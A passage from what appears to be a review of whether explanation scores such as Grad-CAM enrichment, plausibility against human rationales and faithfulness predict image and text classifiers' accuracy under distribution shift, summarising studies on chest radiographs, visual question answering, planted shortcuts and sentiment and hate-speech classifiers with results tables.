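| Transformer, enrichment | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
| Transformer, change from adding enrichment | +0.000 | +0.005 | +0.002 |

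Confidence predicted errors only modestly well, but enrichment barely predicted them at all in five of the six cases. Adding enrichment to the combined detector never helped noticeably, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site. With so many decisions, this is good evidence that the benefit is negligible.

In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were false. Keeping only the more confident half of the flags lowered this to 42.1%, and keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50.3%. At NIH, keeping the half with the highest enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

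Enrichment is a coarse measure, which limits what we can conclude from these results about a careful reader. Fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's flags had maps less concentrated on the chest than an evenly spread map would be, and typical enrichment was almost the same for correct and false flags. A map can also highlight the wrong part of the chest. A radiologist might notice that, but only after finding the disease in the image, and would then have little need for the map.

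### Why the map adds so little to the score

For many convolutional networks, there is a mathematical reason not to treat the map as a second opinion. DenseNet-121's last layer before the answer consists of 1,024 feature maps. The network averages each one into a single number, multiplies the numbers by weights and adds them up to get the score for a class. Call the value of feature map $k$ at grid position $(u,v)$ $A_k(u,v)$, its weight for class $c$ $w_{kc}$, and the class's fixed starting value $b_c$. The class activation map is

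$$M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_{kc}\,A_k(u,v),$$

and for a grid of $H$ by $W$ cells the score is

$$z_c = b_c + \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v).$$

So the score is the average of the map plus a constant. For such a network, Grad-CAM produces the same map, rescaled and with negative values set to zero. The heatmap uses the same features and weights as the score and shows how the score is distributed over the image.

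In this study, the grid had 100 cells. Suppose the score for a nodule is 2 above its starting value, so the cells of the map add up to 200. On one radiograph, ten cells over a real nodule might contribute 20 each. On another, ten cells over a blood vessel that resembles a nodule might also contribute 20 each. Both radiographs would get the same score and a map with a bright spot in the lung, but on the second, the same error in the features would have produced both the false score and the convincing map.

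A map could still be useful, because it keeps the location of the evidence, which the score discards. For flagged findings, enrichment was almost uncorrelated with confidence, so it could have added new information about errors, but the measurements show that it added very little. Strong but mistaken evidence for a finding lies in the chest, just as real evidence does. The formula only partly explains why the maps added so little, because the transformer doesn't compute its score by averaging a map in this way, and its explanations were no more useful.

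### A check that reversed between hospitals

For the convolutional network, adding enrichment made error detection worse in Hanoi. At NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector fitted there assigned them a slightly higher chance of error. In Hanoi, flags with concentrated maps were more often right. LIME and SHAP scores changed in the same direction, so the reversal was not specific to Grad-CAM.

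A change in the mix of findings can cause such a reversal. At NIH, the typical enrichment was 1.94 for an enlarged heart and 1.44 for infiltration, a hazy shadowing of the lung. In an invented example, 30% of enlarged-heart flags and 40% of infiltration flags are correct at one hospital. Flags with high enrichment, most of which are for enlarged hearts, are therefore wrong more often than those with low enrichment. If the shares at another hospital are 70% and 20%, flags with high enrichment are right more often. The map does not help anyone tell a correct enlarged-heart flag from a false one at either hospital.

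Chapagai and colleagues think this explains much of what they saw, because enrichment was close to chance at both sites when they looked at one finding at a time. The labels may also have contributed, since some of the "false" flags at NIH were probably real findings that the software-extracted labels had missed, with maps that matched those findings.

Chapagai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mamun and others with a similar result. On outside data, the share of attribution inside the lungs stayed largely stable while the networks' confidence became less trustworthy, so someone monitoring the attribution maps would not have noticed the problem.

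A hospital could re-estimate the relationship from its own labelled cases. When Chapagai and colleagues did this, enrichment still did not help detect false flags, but it did help detect missed findings, raising the AUC at Stanford by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer. In missed cases, the convolutional network's evidence tended to be concentrated in the chest but too weak to pass the cut-off. They added this analysis after the planned ones, and would rather use the labelled cases to choose new cut-offs.

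## Images and questions about images: do better-placed explanations predict shifted accuracy?

In a chest radiograph, the evidence for almost any finding is in the chest, so a map can highlight the chest whether the prediction is right or wrong. Questions about pictures are a harder test because the right region changes with the question. For example, a question about the colour of a bus and a question about what its driver is wearing depend on different parts of the same photograph.

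In visual question answering (VQA), the usual shortcut is to guess the answer from the question without using the picture. If most training questions that begin "What sport" have the answer "tennis", a model can do well by guessing tennis. To expose such guessing, researchers rearrange the data so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. The best-known test of this kind is VQA-CP ("changing priors").

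### Random regions worked as well as the right ones

Two training methods from 2019, HINT and SCR, use people's judgments of which image regions matter for answering a question. Both measure how sensitive the model's answer is to each region. HINT penalises a model for ranking the regions differently from people. SCR penalises a model when its correct answer depends more on an unimportant region than on an important one. Each method raised accuracy on VQA-CP by eight to ten percentage points, apparently because the models had learned to rely on the right regions.

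Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong regions. In one version they reversed the human scores, so the training favoured the regions people had considered irrelevant. In others they used random scores, either fixed or redrawn on every pass through the data so that the model had no stable region to learn.

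| Regions the training favoured | HINT, shifted accuracy | SCR, shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant according to people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant according to people | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between the four trained versions were not statistically significant. The version with human regions and the versions with wrong regions were also either both right or both wrong on about 90% of individual questions.

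A control like this keeps the extra penalty and the extra training but removes the information in the human marks. Since the gain survived, the marks cannot have caused it. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the penalties simply made it harder for the model to fit its training data. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to between 70% and 76%, and what was lost included the guessing habits that lower accuracy on VQA-CP. On a version of the data where the common answers stay the same, HINT and SCR lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. The team then tried a penalty that uses no regions and pushes the score of every answer, including the right one, towards zero. Applying it to only 1% of the training questions raised shifted accuracy to 48.9%.

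Neither method was very successful at teaching models to rely on the right image regions, so the control does not show that relying on them is useless. When the HINT model answered correctly, the most influential region was one of the three most relevant only 30% of the time. For SCR, the figure was 20%. Both figures were still higher than those of the versions trained on wrong regions, so a reviewer comparing explanations would have preferred the models trained on human marks, although they were no more accurate on the shifted questions.

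An explanation-based review relies on the claim that a score for explanations can forecast which models will have higher shifted accuracy. This is easy to confuse with the claims that training with human marks raises shifted accuracy and that it does so by changing the evidence a model uses. Even if both of those were true, they would not establish that the score can forecast accuracy. HINT and SCR did raise accuracy, but not for the reason their inventors gave.

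### A gain that depended on the human marks

Ying and colleagues developed a method in 2022, VisFIS, whose gain did not survive the random-region control. The models they used receive a list of detected objects instead of raw pixels, and human marks divide these objects into important and unimportant ones. VisFIS adds four objectives to ordinary training:

- Sufficiency: the model should answer correctly when it can see only the important objects.
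- Uncertainty: it should spread its probability evenly over all answers when it can see only the unimportant objects.
- Invariance: unimportant objects should have attribution scores of zero.
- Alignment: the attribution scores should resemble the human scores.

Sufficiency and uncertainty change what the model sees and need no explanation method. If $x_{\text{imp}}$ and $x_{\text{unimp}}$ are the inputs with only important or only unimportant objects visible, their penalties are

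$$L_{\text{suff}} = \text{CE}\big(f(x_{\text{imp}}),\, y\big), \qquad L_{\text{unc}} = \text{KL}\big(U \,\|\, f(x_{\text{unimp}})\big).$$

CE is the usual loss for a wrong answer, and KL measures how far the model's probabilities are from the uniform distribution $U$. Invariance and alignment act on the explanation, which the team computed using input gradients.

They tested VisFIS on three datasets. CLEVR-XAI has computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes, with exact masks of the relevant ones. GQA has photographs, with questions generated from a list of the objects in each. For VQA-HAT, people answered questions about blurred photographs by using a mouse to sharpen the parts they needed, and the sharpened parts serve as the rationale. To create a shift, they grouped questions by their first few words and split each group 80/20 between the familiar and shifted sets, randomly choosing which set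 got the larger share. The table gives shifted accuracy for UpDn, a small network from 2018.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Random objects hidden, no human marks | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| VisFIS | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS with random marks | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

With random marks, VisFIS did worse than ordinary training, so its gain came from information in the human marks. The seven-point gain on CLEVR-XAI may overstate the benefit. VisFIS gained between 2.4 and 3.4 points on three other splits of the same data, and about one point with LXMERT, a stronger network from 2019.

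Ying and colleagues also randomised the marks for one objective at a time on CLEVR-XAI. Random marks for sufficiency lowered shifted accuracy from 43.8% to 36.7%, which eliminated the gain. Random marks for alignment lowered it to 39.6%, and random marks for uncertainty lowered it only to 41.9%. With random marks for invariance, accuracy did not fall and was 44.2%. Invariance is the objective closest to a reviewer's check that a map avoids the irrelevant parts of a picture, yet accuracy did not depend on which parts the training treated as irrelevant.

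The most accurate models did not have the most plausible explanations either. On CLEVR-XAI, the rank correlation between the model's importance scores and the human ones was 0.29 after ordinary training and 0.23 after VisFIS. Alignment alone raised the correlation to 0.37, with an accuracy of 41.6% on shifted questions. Ranking these models by plausibility would put VisFIS below ordinary training, even though VisFIS was seven percentage points more accurate on shifted questions.

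The gains on photographs may have been smaller partly because the models' input often lacked the information the marks pointed to. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that the list of detected objects contained everything needed for the answer in only 30% of the GQA training questions. If the detector has labelled a cow as something else, training the model to rely on that object teaches it the wrong thing. Marks based only on position made this worse, because more than half of the objects they selected were irrelevant neighbours.

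Reich and Schultz corrected the object descriptions during training, then tested on shifted questions for which the detector had found everything. VisFIS's advantage over ordinary training rose from 1.7 points to 6.3. The corrections also improved ordinary training by 6.6 points, without any guidance on where to look. On VQA-HAT, whose annotations cover far fewer kinds of object, the corrections did not consistently help, and models that relied more on the right objects were not consistently more accurate.

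### Plausibility mattered only where explanations were faithful

Across the CLEVR-XAI models of Ying and colleagues, average plausibility correlated at only 0.14 with accuracy, and the margin of error included zero. The team found a much stronger pattern among four million individual predictions, grouped by how faithful the explanation was. They measured faithfulness by keeping only the highlighted objects and recording how far the model's confidence fell. In the most faithful group, which contained about half of the predictions, confidence fell by no more than one percentage point.

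In that group, the model was right about 90% of the time when its explanation was as plausible as possible, and about 12.5% when the explanation was as implausible as possible. Among unfaithful explanations, plausibility made essentially no difference to accuracy. The pattern was a little weaker in some other datasets and models, but always in the same direction.

Chapagai and colleagues found almost no such relationship in chest radiographs, probably because the task was different. A question about a small red cube in a scene full of shapes has one right object, and a model that used another has probably misunderstood the question. But to measure plausibility in these experiments, the right objects had to be marked for every question, and someone who can mark them for a new question could usually check the model's answer directly.

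The pattern for single predictions disappeared in the averages because the models differed in which of their explanations were faithful. In models with low average plausibility, about half of the least plausible explanations were also in the least faithful group. The explanations in both groups revealed little about what the model had used, and the answers they accompanied were often right. A reviewer who averages plausibility over a sample of cases would mark such a model down for explanations that did not describe how it reached its answers.

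### A direct test of prediction

Ying and colleagues then asked whether scores measured on familiar questions could forecast accuracy on shifted ones. Besides plausibility and faithfulness, they used three "right for the right reason" metrics:

- accuracy when the model sees only the important objects
- average confidence when it sees only the unimportant ones, where lower is better
- how often the answer stays the same when unimportant objects are added

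They trained about 100 UpDn models on CLEVR-XAI, fitted a statistical model to 90 of them and used it to predict how accurate the other ten would be on the shifted data. They repeated this 10,000 times with different splits of the models.

| Scores used for the forecast | Correlation with shifted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy with important objects only | 0.333 |
| Stability when unimportant objects are added | 0.157 |
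| Confidence with unimportant objects only | 0.021 |
| In-distribution accuracy | 0.863 |
| In-distribution accuracy and the three metrics above | 0.852 |
| In-distribution accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness | 0.861 |
| In-distribution accuracy and average confidence | 0.907 |

Adding the three metrics improved the fit to the 90 models from 0.870 to 0.874 but made the forecast for the other ten slightly worse, as happens when extra predictors fit noise. In three further settings with 45 models each, adding the metrics changed the correlation by −0.039, −0.004 and, on GQA, +0.016.

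The training methods' average accuracies ranged from 69.7% to 72.8% on in-distribution questions and from 33.3% to 43.8% on shifted ones. Such a narrow in-distribution range normally weakens a correlation, but in-distribution accuracy still predicted shifted accuracy well. The correlation of 0.863 left about a quarter of the variance unexplained. Adding the model's average confidence explained some of that remainder, but it made the forecast worse for LXMERT.

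However, the way the models were trained favours in-distribution accuracy as a predictor. They shared an architecture and a training set and differed only in training objective and random seed, and the objectives tended to raise or lower in-distribution and shifted accuracy together. VisFIS had the highest average on both kinds of question, and VisFIS with random marks had the lowest on both. In-distribution accuracy therefore partly measured how well a training method had worked. There was no obvious counterpart to the marker model, which beats the lesion model at hospital A. The result is good evidence that explanation scores add nothing when a team is choosing between variants of one model whose in-distribution and shifted accuracy rise and fall together. It is much weaker evidence about tasks like the tumour slides, where in-distribution accuracy can't separate the candidates.

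### Shifted tests that do not require the right region

If a model can pass a shifted test without using the right evidence, no explanation score can predict the test's result well. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) found this weakness in the common VQA tests. The study altered the objects in the input to check whether each answer depended on the relevant ones, which it calls good grounding. On two shifted tests built from GQA, one of which uses the same kind of shift as the VisFIS experiments, about two-thirds of the correct answers had bad grounding.

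Reich and Schultz therefore built a test that is hard to pass by guessing. They took questions whose answer is the name of an object and replaced that object's description in the input, for example swapping the description of a cat for that of a dog. The question stayed the same, so a model had to read the right object to give the new answer. They tested four trainable networks, each in one version with ordinary training and one trained on corrected object descriptions. They also tested VLR, a system that looks up answers by fixed rules.

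| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Good grounding on original questions | Accuracy on altered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 40.1% | 34.0% | 16.3% |
| LXMERT | 42.0% | 30.8% | 13.8% |
| MMN | 43.1% | 40.1% | 21.1% |
| MAC | 40.4% | 31.6% | 15.8% |
| UpDn, corrected training | 41.7% | 42.9% | 64.4% |
| LXMERT, corrected training | 42.2% | 41.4% | 58.7% |
| MMN, corrected training | 43.8% | 43.7% | 59.9% |
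| MAC, corrected training | 40.8% | 42.8% | 63.9% |
| VLR | 39.1% | 47.2% | 81.2% |

Across the nine models, accuracy on the altered questions correlates at −0.11 with accuracy on the original questions and at 0.92 with grounding. The model that did best on the altered questions was the least accurate on the original ones. Anyone choosing by grounding would have picked that model, which makes this the most favourable result for explanation-based review in this field.

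Grounding predicts accuracy on the altered questions less well than 0.92 suggests. The models form two clusters, one below 22% on those questions and one above 58%, and a developer would already know which models had the corrected training. Grounding could be a poor guide to which cluster a model was in. The ordinary MMN and the corrected LXMERT had almost the same grounding, 40.1% and 41.4%, but their accuracies on the altered questions were 21.1% and 58.7%. The grounding score also comes from changing objects and seeing how the answer changes, which is close to what the test does. It resembles the direct queries of Bilodeau and colleagues more than a heatmap a reviewer would look at.

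The two studies' results differ but are compatible. In one, models could still gain accuracy on the test by guessing, and their shifted accuracy rose and fell with their in-distribution accuracy. Explanation scores did not improve on in-distribution accuracy as a predictor there. In the other, the test required models to use the right evidence, and a score based on edits separated good models from bad ones even though their in-distribution accuracy was almost the same.

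### Patches, backgrounds and colour casts

In VQA, researchers can only estimate how much a model relies on its shortcut. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, planted shortcuts in images to measure this directly. They pasted pictures of clothing onto small photographs and trained models to sort the clothing into ten classes. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the subject of the background photograph, or a colour cast over the whole image, and it indicated the right class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the shifted test, the shortcut was random.

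As the correlation in training got stronger, the ordinary models did better on familiar images and worse on shifted ones, so they had learned the shortcuts. The team then added the four VisFIS objectives one at a time, using the exact outline of the clothing as the rationale. The main results are for a convolutional network, and a vision transformer gave broadly similar results.

The invariance and alignment objectives, which penalise the attributions, made the explanations much more plausible. The share of attribution on the clothing rose by as much as 14 percentage points on average, but shifted accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency, which shows the network the clothing on a plain background and needs no explanations, raised shifted accuracy by as much as 4.8 points on average but improved plausibility less. Dembinsky and colleagues reported each objective at the strength that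 gave the highest accuracy on the shifted test, so these results are best cases. A developer without shifted data could not choose the strength this way. Several of the gains also came with losses on familiar images.

To find out whether the evidence had changed, they tested the networks on images that showed only the clothing or only the shortcut, and calculated

$$\Phi = \text{accuracy on clothing alone} - \text{accuracy on shortcut alone}.$$

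Sufficiency training raised $\Phi$ most reliably for the corner squares and the strongly correlated backgrounds, which are also the settings where it most improved shifted accuracy. This supports the claim that such training helps by changing what a model uses. Penalising attributions changed the maps more, but it changed $\Phi$ less and less consistently.

Those maps could easily have misled a reviewer. The penalties acted on input gradients, and plausibility improved most for input gradients and closely related methods. It improved less, and less consistently, for occlusion, LIME and SHAP. A reviewer who used an explanation method unrelated to the one used in training would therefore have seen a smaller improvement in the same networks.

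Faithfulness scores did not identify the better networks either. When the background indicated the class in 95% of the training images, sufficiency raised shifted accuracy and increased reliance on the clothing, but faithfulness fell for all six explanation methods. A bad network can still score high on faithfulness, for example if it relies on a corner square and the map highlights that square.

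Colour casts were the hardest shortcut to remove. If $o$ is the clothing, $b$ the background, $m$ a mask that is 1 on the clothing and 0 elsewhere, and the cast adds a tint $t$ to every pixel, the image is

$$x = m\,o + (1-m)\,b + t .$$

Replacing everything outside the mask with a plain grey $g$ gives

$$m\,x + (1-m)\,g = m\,(o + t) + (1-m)\,g .$$

Removing the background leaves the tint on the clothing, where it still indicates the class, so sufficiency training keeps pairing the shortcut with the right label. Penalties on attribution outside the mask don't prevent this either, because a network can read the tint entirely from pixels inside the mask and still produce a plausible map. The uncertainty objective trains the network to give uncertain predictions for tinted images without the clothing, but a network could satisfy this by using the tint only when clothing is present. Randomly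 changing the colours of the training images would break the link between tint and class, but somebody would first have to suspect that the network was using colour as a shortcut.

### Explanations kept consistent across data sources

A team with data from several sources can avoid masks. In *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that the proper evidence for a class should be the same in every source, while shortcuts tend to appear in only one. For example, a coyote looks much the same at every wildlife camera, but the branches behind it differ.

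No two cameras photograph the same coyote in the same pose, so their heatmaps cannot be compared pixel by pixel. The method gets round this by blending pairs of images. It takes images $x$ and $x'$ of the same class from different sources, blends them in proportions $\tau$ and $1-\tau$, and penalises the difference between the explanation of the blend and the blend of the two explanations:

$$D\big[\,g(\tau x + (1-\tau)x'),\;\; \tau\, g(x) + (1-\tau)\, g(x')\,\big].$$

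Here $g$ is the explanation, such as a Grad-CAM map, and $D$ is a measure of difference. A map that spreads attribution evenly over every image would trivially minimize this penalty, so another penalty keeps the explanations sparse.

Li and colleagues trained on all but one source and tested on the one left out. Average accuracy over four camera locations rose from 46.1% with ordinary training to 53.0%. Over four collections of everyday photographs, it rose from 77.5% to 79.5%. When the task was to estimate how built-up each patch of land is, errors on unseen regions of the world fell by 18.5%. Such changes of place occur in practice, and the gain at the cameras is large.

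Blending images can improve accuracy by itself, so Mixup, an established method that blends images and labels without using explanations, is a partial control. Its accuracy was 47.9% at the cameras and 77.4% on the photographs, which suggests that most of the new method's gain did not come from blending alone. The control is only partial because Mixup blends random pairs, while the new method pairs images of the same class from different sources. A control more like the random-region one would keep these pairs and the penalty but use a meaningless explanation.

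The consistency score itself predicted accuracy poorly. The team tested the two penalties separately with one photograph collection left out, and measured inconsistency relative to ordinary training.

| Training | Inconsistency of explanations | Accuracy on the unseen collection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.000 | 74.6% |
| Consistency penalty only | 0.909 | 78.1% |
| Sparsity penalty only | 0.364 | 71.2% |
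| Both | 0.773 | 80.2% |

The version with by far the most consistent explanations was the least accurate of the four. Sparsity probably improved the consistency score by shrinking all the attributions, leaving less room for them to differ. At the cameras, a rival method that also trains on explanations had much more consistent explanations than Mixup (0.387 against 0.982, where lower is more consistent) but almost the same accuracy. The training helped, but ranking the models by the score it optimised would have been a poor guide to their accuracy.

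Li and colleagues also found that explanations became less faithful on changed data. They revealed an image's pixels in order of importance and measured how quickly the model's confidence recovered. With ordinary training on the camera images, the score fell from 0.778 at familiar locations to 0.584 at new ones. A reviewer who checks faithfulness before deployment may therefore overestimate how trustworthy the maps will be afterwards.

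### The same masks without the explanations

Comparing against random regions tests whether it matters which regions are marked, but not whether it helps to apply the marks through the model's explanations. A team with masks could use them more simply, for instance by pasting each object onto a random background. A fair test of training on attributions therefore includes a second model trained with the same masks by a simpler method of this kind.

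Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, included controls of this kind. Their method divides an image into regions $V$ and searches for small sets of regions that support the answer $y$. It scores a set $S$ by

$$F(S) = p(y \mid S) + 1 - p(y \mid V \setminus S),$$

which is high when the model keeps its answer on seeing only $S$ and loses it when $S$ is hidden. If the most influential region lies outside the human mask, training penalises its score. Regions outside the mask that come later in the ranking incur a penalty only for what they add to the regions already chosen. Uninfluential background is therefore left alone, whereas the penalty of Ross and colleagues applies to every pixel outside the mask.

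Chen and colleagues tried the method on image classifiers and on an agent that operates computer programs using a multimodal language model. For the agent, the mask was the button or field it should click. The classifier controls were given the same masks through changes to the training images, and the agent controls were given the same target boxes through a reward for clicking inside them. Chen and colleagues report that their method improved both accuracy and agreement with the masks. For the classifiers, agreement also improved under most combinations of model and independent explanation method, so the change was not limited to the kind of explanation used in training. They call the agent experiment preliminary because it was a single run on 936 tasks.

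This is a better design than comparing guided training only with ordinary training, which uses no masks. The clothing experiment of Dembinsky and colleagues contains a similar comparison, because sufficiency and the attribution penalties use identical outlines. In that experiment, the simpler use of the masks improved shifted accuracy more. Which approach works better may depend on the attribution method and on how cleanly a mask separates the object from the shortcut. Chen and colleagues treat the masks as possibly incomplete guidance, and do not take a high agreement score as proof that a model relies on the marked evidence or will be reliable once deployed.

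## Text classifiers: does agreement with human rationales carry over to new data?

A reviewer can mark the right evidence more precisely in a sentence than in a photograph. Marking "horrible" in a film review selects only that word, whereas an outline around a shirt or a lung also includes any tint or texture inside it. Words are discrete, so deleting one removes it completely. Many text shortcuts are also words that anyone can read, like "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier. If agreement with human rationales predicts accuracy on changed data anywhere, it is likely to do so for text.

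People can't always recognise a word as a shortcut just by reading it, though. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) searched for shortcuts in SNLI, a dataset in which a model judges whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They found 3,496 features, nearly all single words, correlated with one of these answers. "Sleeping" and "nobody" were correlated with "contradicts", "outdoors" with "follows", and "for" with "neither".

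Suppose the first sentence describes a man running and the second says he is sleeping. A highlight on "sleeping" looks right whether the model compared the two sentences or just learned that "sleeping" tends to appear in contradictions. In the strongest association, the second sentence tends to follow from the first when at least 80% of its words also appear in the first. No single highlighted word would show that a model relies on this overlap.

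### Training models to use the words people marked

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, trained language models to rely on the words in human rationales, and then tested them on several kinds of new data. In one version, the loss was

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\lvert \hat r_t - r_t\rvert ,$$

where $n$ is the number of words, $\hat r_t$ is the attribution score of word $t$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and $r_t$ is 1 if a person marked the word and 0 otherwise. They computed the scores in three ways, from gradients multiplied by the input, from the attention weights in the model's last layer, or with an extractor trained to produce them. They also tried five other ways of measuring the mismatch. All the models were versions of BigBird-Base, a language model from 2020.

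For sentiment analysis, they trained on short film reviews (SST) and tested on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and long film reviews. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, they trained on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human rationales, and tested on MNLI. The table gives accuracy for the reviews and average F1 for the sentence pairs, using the loss above.

| Training | SST (familiar) | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | e-SNLI (familiar) | MNLI |
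|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Guided, gradient scores | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Guided, attention scores | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| Guided, trained extractor | 94.7 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 94.5 | 73.3 | 44.2 |

Guided training with gradient or attention scores made almost no difference to accuracy on SST but raised it on all three new collections of reviews. The sizes of the gains are uncertain because each figure averages only three runs. On long film reviews, the ordinary model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, which is larger than the gain on those reviews.

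Across all 18 combinations of scores and mismatch measures, accuracy on SST, the in-distribution data, stayed between 93.8% and 94.9%, while accuracy on long film reviews ranged from 74.7% to 96.7%. An explanation score would have been especially useful here because the models' SST accuracies were so similar. But Joshi and colleagues measured only the finished models' accuracy, not how closely the words the models highlighted matched those highlighted by humans.

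### Small changes that reverse the answer

A contrast set contains test cases with small edits that change their meaning. Suppose the first sentence is "One dog is asleep on the porch" and the second is "There is one dog on the porch", which follows from it. Changing "one" to "three" in the second sentence produces a contradiction, although the two sentences still share most of their words. A model that relies on word overlap would give the same answer to both versions. The main score, consistency, is the share of cases in which a model gets the original and every edited version right.

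Joshi and colleagues found that guided training with gradient scores raised consistency on IMDb film reviews from 73.9% to 81.5%. Consistency is the share of examples for which a model gets both the original and edited versions right. On sentence pairs, guided training raised accuracy on the edited versions from 43.7% to 52.0%, but consistency rose only from 16.8% to 17.5%.

The study also used functional tests, which are artificial examples that each check one ability, such as coping with typos or negation. On a test that added a negative phrase to texts about flights, the ordinary model failed 22.9% of the time, while the models guided by gradient scores failed between 14.8% and 20.7% of the time.

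The best training method depended on the test. One mismatch measure requires only that marked words score higher than unmarked ones. Training with this measure and gradient scores gave the best overall results on the functional tests, but lower accuracy than ordinary training on all three new collections of reviews. A team choosing a model would therefore need to know what kind of new data to expect.

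### Rationales from a word list, and very few rationales

Marking every training text by hand is expensive, so Joshi and colleagues also made rationales automatically, by combining two published lists of sentiment words and treating any listed word as part of the rationale. With gradient scores, accuracy was 92.0% on Amazon, 94.1% on Yelp and 95.8% on long film reviews, about the same as with hand-marked rationales. Consistency on the IMDb contrast set was slightly higher, at 83.5%. But on the functional tests, only one of six models trained with the word list failed less often than the ordinary model.

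The word "terrible" suggests a negative review whether the subject is a film or a restaurant, which may be why the list worked so well on new collections. No comparable list exists for photographs, because a pixel in a given position means something different in every picture.

Accuracy on long film reviews did not rise steadily as more training reviews were given hand-marked rationales. It was 92.4% with rationales for a random 5% of the training reviews, 86.2% with 15%, 89.8% with half and 95.5% with all of them. When the team instead chose the 5% in which even the most important words had low attribution scores, accuracy was 96.5%.

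They also compared the value of marking words with that of labelling more reviews. Marking the evidence in a review took about 110 seconds, and assigning a label took about 141. Starting from 1,000 labelled reviews, half an hour of marking (enough for 16 reviews) was about as useful on the new collections as 24 hours of labelling (enough for 615). Sixteen reviews seem too few to teach a model much about which words matter.

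None of the comparisons trained a model towards randomly chosen words, which is a serious gap. In visual question answering, the equivalent control showed that HINT and SCR worked just as well with the wrong regions, while VisFIS did not. Without such a control, the gains Joshi and colleagues reported might come partly from the penalty itself, which pushes a model to concentrate on fewer words, whichever they are. Their results with the word list don't rule this out, because that training used the same penalty.

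### Hate speech on a second dataset

Hate-speech classifiers often rely on a shortcut, flagging any text that contains words such as "Muslim" or "gay", even when the text is harmless. Joshi and colleagues marked a list of these words as unimportant, whereas a rationale usually marks the important words. They trained on posts from a white-supremacist forum and tested on posts from Twitter and Gab, another social network.

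To check whether the shortcut had gone, they compared the false alarm rate for texts that mention each group with the overall rate, and added up the differences. Four of the five mismatch measures raised this total on all three datasets. Only the measure that compares rankings lowered it, from 1.11 to 0.56 on the forum, from 1.64 to 0.92 on Twitter and from 1.09 to 0.59 on Gab. It also raised accuracy on Gab from 89.4% to 92.8%. Even when people can list the words a model should not rely on, penalising attribution to those words does not reliably stop the model from using them.

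In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) trained 30 versions of DistilBERT, a small language model, on HateXplain, a collection of posts with human rationales. They added a loss that rewards the model for giving the correct class a higher score from the words people marked than from random words in the same text, and gave this loss a different weight in each version. They measured plausibility by comparing LIME explanations with the human rationales, then tested each version's accuracy on HatEval, a collection of tweets about specific groups.

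As the weight increased, plausibility and accuracy on HatEval mostly rose together, while accuracy on HateXplain fell. Advocates of review would hope for this pattern, since choosing by in-distribution accuracy would have meant selecting the wrong model. The changes were small, however, as two of the versions show (figures are percentage-point changes from ordinary training).

| Version | HateXplain accuracy | Plausibility | HatEval accuracy |
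|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller loss at home | −0.80 | +1.1 | +0.47 |
| Larger loss at home | −3.64 | +0.97 | +1.32 |

The version with almost three times the gain on HatEval had slightly less plausible explanations, so a reviewer ranking the two by plausibility would have chosen the version that improved less. The result comes from one model and one pair of datasets, with no margin of error for the second dataset. That is enough to justify a larger study, but too little to base a deployment decision on.

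### Faithfulness scores in a new domain

A reviewer might monitor a model's faithfulness scores to keep checking it after deployment. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) found that these scores often rose when a model was used on a new kind of text, though they had expected the scores to fall. They trained classifiers built on the language model BERT on six collections of reviews and tested each on two others.

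They adjusted sufficiency and comprehensiveness for how the model responds to a blank input. Let $p(x)$ be its confidence in its answer on the full text, $p(R)$ its confidence on the highlighted words alone, $p(x \setminus R)$ its confidence without them, and $p(0)$ its confidence on a blank input. When removing words lowers confidence, the scores are

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{p(R)-p(0)}{p(x)-p(0)}, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{p(x)-p(x\setminus R)}{p(x)-p(0)} .$$

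A score can therefore rise because the denominator shrinks. In an invented example, a model is 95% confident on a familiar text and 55% confident on a blank one. Deleting the highlighted words lowers its confidence on the familiar text to 85%, so comprehensiveness is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. On an unfamiliar text, deleting the highlighted words lowers its confidence from 75% to 68%, so comprehensiveness is 0.07/0.20, or 0.35. The score is higher even though the deletion lowered confidence by less.

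Chrysostomou and Aletras exposed the problem by also scoring randomly chosen words. These are the sufficiency scores for a model trained on Yelp:

| Highlighted words | Yelp (familiar) | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Attention weights times their gradients | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.34 |

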